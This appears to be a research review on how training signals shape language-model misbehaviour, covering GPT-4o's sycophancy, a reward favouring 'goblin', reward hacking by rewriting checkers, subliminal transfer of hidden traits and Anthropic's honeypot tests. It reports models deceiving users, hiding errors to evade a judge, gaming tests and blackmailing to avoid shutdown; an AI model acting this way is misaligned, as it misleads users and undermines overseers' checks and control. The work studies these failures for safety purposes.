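The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

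Despite the complaints, the A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have kept enjoying the flattery. Even if the test measured people's immediate reactions correctly, it could still have been a bad guide to whether OpenAI should release the model.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and the April reward cannot have caused that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the "last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

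*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests several families of open models after each stage of training and finds that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, generally added the most sycophancy. On one measure, preference training reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and direct preference optimisation raised it by only 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. User votes may still have had a large effect on GPT-4o, but the examples it imitated in supervised fine-tuning could also have contributed.

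After the incident, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, it had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would still reward any behaviour that keeps them satisfied.

Frequent use is an unreliable sign that a chatbot is good for someone. In a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked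 memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

### Simulated votes and a judge with a veto

A developer might hope to keep learning from users' votes and have a judge remove the bad examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested this idea before the GPT-4o incident. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

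1. The model talks with simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings become good examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest become bad ones.
4. KTO, the training method used in DMAPO, updates the model on both sets of examples.

The researchers deliberately chose situations in which a harmful reply could please the user.

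| Situation | What the simulated user liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
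| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had used supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations. This gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the problem does not depend on reinforcement learning or on training against rejected examples.

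The model also learned to treat users differently. In one experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, half of the users rewarded harmful replies, and the model learned to behave badly with them based on an arbitrary cue: their profiles mentioned red objects, while the other users' profiles mentioned blue ones.

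Williams and colleagues then added the veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and excluded those it considered harmful from the good examples. They tried four versions. One gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction to look for harm, and another gave it written principles like those of Constitutional AI. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded anything above 2. The last version used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

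The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best, and the researchers were surprised by how poorly they worked. The veto failed in two ways.

In the booking task, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which also let it avoid mentioning the error. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this tactic, even though the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In the task of advising on harmful actions, the judge similarly overlooked subtle encouragement.

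The judge did much better in the therapy and political tasks. It removed much of the harmful behaviour from the training examples, and what remained was far milder than the model's usual output. But a model trained on the remaining borderline conversations could still learn to give harmful replies consistently.

This happened partly because the veto left the users' ratings in place. A conversation had to please the user and pass the judge to become a good example, so training still favoured the most pleasing replies that the judge would accept. Once the judge rejected lies, steering became the best remaining way to get a high rating.

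These results are weak evidence of how often a real chatbot would develop such behaviour. The users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and no real person was affected by bad advice. GPT-4o-mini also made most of the harm measurements, so an error it made as a filter could recur when it evaluated the trained model. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the steering, but it is less clear that one would solve the therapy problem, because the original judge had already recognised much of the harm there.

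Adding ordinary safety data did not work well either. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy task barely fell, although the model did better on public safety tests. Sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often showed no change after training on user approval, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. A launch test for sycophancy like the one OpenAI promised in 2025 could therefore miss a model that flatters only certain people or only in certain situations.

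### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, increases that did not look alarming at the time.

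The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the goblin mentions. To find out whether training had added to the effect, OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

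Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks had both more mentions of goblins and higher scores, but it does not show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, in which case a reward for playfulness would favour them too. Training would make the word more common in either case. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the difference in scores was.

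OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a preference model, an LLM judge with written instructions, or something else. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a guess, made before OpenAI published its findings, that a couple of raters had liked the imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's account is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

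The same post shows how easily a small test can miss a habit like this. If a word appears in one response in a thousand, ten responses will almost always contain none. The post's author asked several GPT models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. The author took this and similar results as evidence that the goblins did not come from training on human feedback, but Chatbot Arena had found the words in its much larger traffic.

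### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without it. The words could still be far rarer in those responses, since they may have started from a lower rate.

The figures from actual use are less even than those from training. PC Gamer, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. The training results follow one model over time, while these figures compare two finished models, but the much smaller rise with the default personality suggests that the habit spread less to ordinary conversations than the training results imply.

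OpenAI describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. If those outputs mention goblins more often than before, a model that imitates them mentions goblins even more. When the company searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

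This loop resembles the repeated retraining that Ferbach and colleagues studied, except that nobody had to choose an example because of its goblins. A harmless metaphor is no reason to reject an answer when examples are selected for correctness or helpfulness.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a habit spreads, using small open models and supervised fine-tuning. They told a model to include a goblin in its answers to ordinary questions, and kept only the answers that did. They then fine-tuned copies of a model on these answers, with a different system prompt for each copy. The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins when answering new questions.

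| System prompt during training | With the same prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Distinctive personas | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Distinctive personas, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", with the original model's own answers mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |

A habit learned under a distinctive persona stayed confined to that persona, unless the researchers had already taught it to the model without one. When they used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common with that prompt than with others. On this evidence, training a model to imitate goblin answers under the Nerdy prompt would not be enough to spread them widely, but reusing those answers as training examples without the prompt could be. This makes OpenAI's second route more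 plausible.

Reinforcement learning may have a different effect. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a flawed test that it could cheat by supplying its own checking function. The model never cheated before training, but afterwards it cheated on 49.8% of problems with the system prompt used in training and on 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. This supports OpenAI's warning that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning does not necessarily stay confined to the situation in which it was rewarded. But cheating on a test is very different from using a favourite word. The training prompt also described an expert programmer, which may be closer to a model's usual manner than a nerdy mentor is.

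The last row of the table suggests a practical remedy. When the researchers mixed in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt, mentions of goblins became rare outside the training prompt but stayed common under it. Original data had a similar stabilising effect in the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. Mentions of the creatures in that model's responses then dropped. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words.

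This filter is the simplest kind of explicit criterion, and it had to be broader than the original complaint. Filtering only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have kept examples with out-of-place raccoons and pigeons, but filtering every animal would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. A word list also leaves the surrounding style unchanged, so if the examples still contain the same forced playfulness, a model could learn another verbal habit that is not on the list.

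The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a temporary measure, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans talk of various creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI's report gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the filtering, so it does not show how well the filtering worked.

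### How strong the causal evidence is

The rollback of GPT-4o is good evidence that something in the April update made the model more sycophantic, because restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced answers. But it does not show which change was responsible. To test whether user votes were, OpenAI would have needed to train the same update without the reward based on them and compare the two models, and it has not reported doing so. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is plausible, since raters elsewhere also favour agreement, but it is more definite than OpenAI's own statement that several changes may have contributed.

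The case against the Nerdy reward is stronger. Mentions of goblins were concentrated in the personality that the reward was supposed to encourage, the reward usually gave higher scores to responses that contained them, and they became more common as training went on. However, OpenAI found this by examining models it had already trained, and it did not report repeating the training without the reward. A drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show that the reward was the cause, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

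It is also unclear which of the two routes affected GPT-5.5. Its frequent mentions of goblins could have come from the examples it imitated, from reinforcement learning with the reward still in place, or from both. OpenAI could distinguish the two routes by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model before any reinforcement learning, one with the creature examples and one with those examples replaced.

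The two incidents also cannot be used to compare human preference with written criteria. The GPT-4o reward came from people's votes, but the source of the Nerdy reward is unknown. If it was a preference model, both incidents began with people's choices, whereas if it was a judge following written instructions, the goblins were an unintended result of a criterion.

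## When every training example passes the filter and the model still misbehaves

OpenAI filtered out examples with creature words on the assumption that a model will not learn a habit from examples that do not show it. Three lines of research test versions of this assumption with supervised fine-tuning, on increasingly clean data. In Countdown-Code, the filter used the wrong criterion, a test that a model could cheat, and about one example in 80 was a cheat. In a 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini, every final answer was honest, but the filter did not check the reasoning before it. In research on subliminal learning, the examples were often only lists of numbers, and no reader could have found the trait that models learned from them.

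### A test that the model could cheat

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with a deliberate loophole. The model must use arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, using each number once. One file contains the problem and another contains the program that checks the answer, and the model returns both. It can pass by solving the problem, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the checker to accept anything. The researchers keep the original problem, so they can tell exactly which passes are real solutions.

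OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check in the returned files. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, although the prompt said that only passing solutions would earn a reward. It sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. On those problems, the filter discarded honest failures and kept the cheats, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

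After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the students almost never cheated on Countdown problems, so a developer who tested them at this stage would have seen little wrong. The researchers then trained the students further with reinforcement learning on new problems, using the same flawed test as the main reward.

Without the fine-tuning stage, six of the eight models tested never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90% during training, and they solved fewer problems honestly as cheating increased. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems. Other models had much lower cheating rates: Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

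Reinforcement learning can reward a cheat only if the model tries one. The fine-tuning examples gave the model a small amount of cheating to start from, which is probably why so few examples mattered so much. If the model cheated as often as its training examples did, a batch of 32 problems with eight attempts each would contain about three cheats. Each would earn the full reward, often on a problem where the honest attempts had failed. This explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that training barely changes a behaviour the starting model almost never shows.

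The best evidence that the cheating examples led the model to cheat comes from an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues removed them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, even though the reward still had its loophole, and the model solved about 78% of the problems by the end, more than with any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to tamper with the checker also suppressed cheating but badly damaged honest performance.

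The share of cheats in the training data also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples that contained 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. Models trained on a higher share started cheating earlier. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating when trained on the 5% set, and at around half when trained on the 10% or 20% set. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with all three sets, so it resisted cheating in the main experiment partly because it had seen too few cheats.

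Khalifa and colleagues also argue that models learn a particular way of cheating from the examples. The fine-tuned 7B model nearly always rewrote the checker, whereas a 3B model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size.

The behavior carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, an LLM judge marked solutions that passed the visible tests by simply copying the expected answers into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share marked rose from 3% before this training to 38% after. The judge agreed only moderately well with human annotators on some of the models, but the increase is much too large for that disagreement to explain.

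The remedy in this case is a better criterion. Checking each example against the original problem would have caught every cheat, and a developer needs to do this only once, before fine-tuning. The check is easy because the task is arithmetic, but no such check exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

In 2025, researchers tried to produce a reward hacker without training on any dishonest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. A correct program fails that test, so a model can pass every test only by writing a special case for that input. The researchers used a system prompt to urge GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time.

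The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and had an LLM judge pick out honest ones. They read many of the selected responses and removed two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with some reasoning followed by an honest program. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. A control model trained on the same honest responses, but with the encouraging prompt left in place, cheated less often than before. The responses were identical, so the difference must come from the prompt that accompanied them. The researchers also reported that their honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheats. That comparison is less convincing because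 the ordinary training kept the encouraging prompt, which may teach a model to cheat mainly when told to.

The model probably still misbehaves because the prompt influenced the reasoning in the training examples as well as the answers. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to write a function that finds the smallest of three numbers. Its reasoning identified a test that expected the wrong result and considered adding a workaround, but it then wrote the correct function. The filter kept this example because the function was correct. But training on it without the prompt teaches the model to consider workarounds when nobody has mentioned them, which may lead it to cheat on another problem.

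After the researchers published their results, people disputed how much of the reasoning looked like this. The published excerpts were all suspicious, so a reader asked for random ones. The researchers drew ten and found two as suspicious as the excerpts, one borderline and seven innocent. An LLM judge then reviewed the reasoning in the dataset and found that half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

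These figures show that the dataset was full of talk about tests, which makes the result easier to explain. But most of this talk is normal for a programmer, and noticing a faulty test is useful. A developer who wanted to filter the reasoning too would have to decide whether remarks that look harmless individually justify rejecting a third or a half of the examples.

The filter may also have changed which problems the model saw. Honest answers are easier to find for problems that are hard to cheat on, and on those problems the model may discuss cheating in its reasoning and then drop the idea. Sampling ten responses per problem reduced this bias, since even problems that were easy to cheat on usually had an honest answer among the ten.

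A hidden trace in GPT-4o-mini's writing, of the kind found in subliminal learning, could also have contributed. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. All of them cheated more than copies trained with the encouraging prompt in place, so something in the examples affected models other than the one that wrote them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden trace may also have played a part. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have helped to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of a hidden trace, and the researchers agreed that this test was worth doing.

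They saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and did not think it explained why leading models cheat. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the method. The model learns less misbehaviour when the training prompt encourages it more than the prompt used to generate the responses did. When the training prompt encourages it less, the result is "a reward hacker despite perfect labeling". Khalifa and colleagues similarly found in Countdown-Code that cheating almost disappeared when they told models about the loophole during training and removed that instruction for the test. In both cases, what a model learns from a response depends partly on the prompt it comes with, which a filter that checks only responses cannot take into account.

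Anthropic's filtering of honeypot transcripts, which comes up in its comparison of selection methods, also had only a small effect.

### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

Reading the reasoning carefully might have solved the problem with GPT-4o-mini. It would not help with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. The basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, has four steps:

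1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, and then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A program removes any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

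Cloud and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that these students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. More worryingly, it reports that a teacher fine-tuned to misbehave broadly also passed on its misbehaviour through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

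The student normally has to share a base model with the teacher to pick up its trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss function. This holds for any training data, even data unrelated to the trait, but it is not guaranteed when the models start from different weights.

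### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded any paraphrase that an LLM judge scored at or below 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and any that contained a word linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

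Students of the teacher prompted to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no animal prompt. The gain for eagles was 11.1 points. The gains for elephants and wolves were each less than three points, and the result for owls was not significant.

In a second version, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. Paraphrases of the same insults by a teacher without a favourite had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone do not explain the rise. A second judge found that the paraphrase had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of cases. People did not check the paraphrases systematically, and some subtle difference in meaning may have survived. But if explicitly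 stating the opposite view does not block a trait, filtering out content related to the trait is unlikely to block it.

### What the student picks up

A few positions in the training text partly explain this. A teacher model with a preference for owls and one with a preference for cats would usually write the same next number. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found most of the effect disappears when training ignores the few positions where the teachers differ.

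Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how those differences could carry a preference. They start from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. For each prompt x, they compare the activations h with and without the animal prompt, and average the difference:

v = average over x of [h(animal prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)].

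The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. When the researchers cancelled this vector while the teacher was writing its lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student still acquired the preference when they replaced the animal prompt with the vector. During training, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Undoing that shift after training removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

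This account also explains why students acquire preferences for some animals and not others. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire these preferences from number lists either. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector and the effect of training on number lists had a correlation of 0.75. A developer could add a trait's vector to a model to estimate in advance whether the model is likely to pass that trait on.

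It also suggests why the models usually have to match. Adding a vector changes a model's output in ways related to the vector's meaning, such as more talk of owls, and in arbitrary ways peculiar to that model. A filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the arbitrary changes. A copy of the same model can predict these changes better by shifting its activations along the same vector, and this shift also gives it the preference. Another model represents owls differently and gets no such benefit. Blank and colleagues tested this and found that OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting number lists from Qwen, a different model. Other researchers, however, have passed traits between different architectures using ordinary language instead of numbers.

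It is less clear that the student acquires an actual preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual experiments use teachers that like the animal, so they don't show whether the student learns to like it or just thinks about it often. The distinction hardly matters for an animal, but it matters for a harmful trait, because a model can think about deception often without wanting to deceive.

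### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most researchers who work with open models fine-tune them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is a product BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is called the rank, and a low rank restricts how the model can change.

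Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the rank. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered "wolf" after being trained, with Qwen's default system prompt, on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. Without this training, the rate was 8.9%.

| Rank | Tested with the same system prompt, % | Tested with an empty system prompt, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
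| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at a middling LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. The choice of prompt mattered too, and with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the wolf rate reached 97.9% at rank 8. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

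Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all the weights, but they interpret this differently. They think full fine-tuning makes the effect too weak to notice, because the steering vector still passed to the student, though more weakly and less consistently. They also found that the effect appeared with adaptive training methods, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

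Other evidence suggests that the effect does not always need LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it in small neural networks, with various training algorithms and even after a single step. They also found it reliably in GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so those results do not show whether the effect can occur without LoRA.

Subliminal learning is real but more fragile than the first results suggested. It is usually tested with matching teacher, student and prompts, which makes it more likely to occur. Similar conditions can arise in practice, since developers often fine-tune a model on its own outputs, many of them use LoRA, and a product may have the same system prompt in training and in use.

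### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the experiment in a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists that the fine-tuned model had written. That copy wrote the lists for the next one, and so on for ten generations. At each step, the filter allowed only digits and punctuation.

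The first teacher mentioned owls in every response to questions about choosing an animal. In three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 responses. Unlike the curators in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, this filter does not favour some passing examples over others, and the preference for owls slowly fades.

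Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because their lists mostly passed the filter, so the decay rates apply only to these chains. Among teachers whose training differed only in the random seed, the filter kept 96.5% of the lists from one and 1.5% from another, although both talked about owls equally often.

The tenth generation also shows how a behavioural test can miss a trait. Without the default system prompt, these students did not mention owls in any of 180 responses. But on every question, their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a student's activation shift to the original model at the strongest setting they used, that model mentioned owls in 19% of responses without the system prompt. The students still contained something that could produce the preference.

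### Removing the visible signs

If hidden traits leave statistical traces, a developer might look for the traces and ban them. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *A balloon effect*, banning characters while the teacher was writing instead of filtering its output afterwards. They found the character that a teacher with a favourite animal or a mood overused most at a given position, compared with a neutral teacher, and banned it there. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, another overused character then appeared. When they banned all digits, a teacher whose favourite animal was the snail wrote "snail" in place of numbers, and when they banned that word, it wrote misspellings of it.

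The booking chatbot of Williams and colleagues also learned to get around its judge's veto, but it learned this from ratings. The snail teacher had a fixed tendency that appeared wherever the rules still allowed it.

Bans did reduce what the students learned. Kim and Choi measured this by how much more probability a student gave one animal's name than another's, which can reveal a shift too small to change its answers. Banning four features left 64% of the transfer, and banning fourteen left 26%. But the obvious differences between the two teachers' numbers were a poor guide to what caused the transfer, so a developer who inspected them could easily remove a harmless one. With fourteen bans, the difference in character frequencies was still 81% of its original size, although most of the transfer had gone. Removing the difference in average first digit left the transfer unchanged.

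Other remedies do not change the examples. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty on how far the student moves from its starting point during training. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. This makes sense because a trait may be obvious in the teacher's behaviour but not in its number lists. Testing the teacher would also have helped in the other two experiments, because o4-mini cheated openly in one and a system prompt had told GPT-4o-mini to cheat in the other.

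### Whether human preference would do better

None of these researchers had people choose the examples, so we can only infer what effect human preference would have had. That effect probably differs for each kind of failure.

A rater who read both files in a Countdown-Code solution would notice a checker that accepts everything and would presumably reject the solution, but one who saw only that it had passed might like it as much as an honest one. An exact check is better than any rater for this task, because about 190 of the 15,599 examples are cheats and people who judge thousands of examples take shortcuts, as OpenAI's GPT-2 labelers probably did.

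Raters might have an advantage over the original filter with GPT-4o-mini's examples, because they would judge the whole response and not just the final program. They could dislike reasoning that considers a workaround. But they could also favour a response that points out a faulty test, since a user would want to know about it, and that would select more of the reasoning that seems to have caused the misbehaviour. Raters shown only the final programs would miss this reasoning, as the filter did.

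People cannot see a teacher model's love of owls in the lists of numbers it generates. If their choices are unrelated to the trait, the covariance formula for selection implies that the trait will be as strong in the selected examples as it was in the pool. Choosing among the teacher's outputs by preference would therefore not solve the problem. Examples that people wrote themselves would avoid it, but only because they did not come from the teacher.

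A model's preferences can introduce a hidden trait into the model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student, rather than a biased teacher, wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge built from the same model then scored each list by how much a prompt about loving cats raised the probability it assigned to that list. After supervised fine-tuning, students trained on the highest-scoring lists preferred cats by only 1.2 points more than students trained on the lowest-scoring ones. With direct preference optimisation, the gap was 13.3 points.

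In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same kind of transfer when a student learned only from a judge's scores on its own outputs. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and usually did not change which animal the student chose.

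In both experiments the judge was a language model with a planted preference, and its score was a probability rather than a reasoned judgment. Human raters share no weights with the student, so they can't pass on a preference in this way, but a preference model that a developer trains from the student's own base model could. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A developer who uses a model to choose examples could therefore lower the risk by taking the judge from another family, while still checking the judge's more visible preferences.

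## Anthropic's comparison of a judge, a preference model and rewriting

Anthropic has filtered training examples for one task in two ways, by a written criterion and by a preference model's score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither filter reduced Claude's misbehavior much, and that training on better responses reduced it far more. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025.

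### The honeypots and the training scenarios

The researchers wanted to stop Claude from harming people to reach its goals when it works as an agent, using tools such as email without a person directing each step. In the best known of their honeypot evaluations, which Anthropic published in 2025, Claude controls an email account at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair, which gives it a motive and material for blackmail. Two other honeypots give it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three evaluations. It could not have learned about the blackmail test in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published the scenario.

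At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, and that in the honeypots Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where AIs in dramatic stories often behave badly. In the research sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a different name, which fits this explanation.

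For training, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. Each gives the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged boats is about to compete with a rival system for all the repairs in the region, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival.

### Two filters on Claude's own responses

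Claude responded to these scenarios, and an LLM judge discarded the transcripts in which Claude took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%.

This is a small improvement for data so similar to the test. A model that reproduced the filtered examples perfectly would never misbehave in the training scenarios, so either Claude learned them imperfectly or what it learned carried over poorly to the evaluation. The filter may also have changed the data little. If Claude misbehaved in about 22% of the training scenarios too, the filter kept 78% of its responses, a KL divergence of only 0.25 nats, and most of the training taught Claude to do what it already did.

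The researchers also filtered by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, and this worked even less well. They don't state the resulting rate in the text. It must have been above 15%, but it is unclear whether it was below the original 22%.

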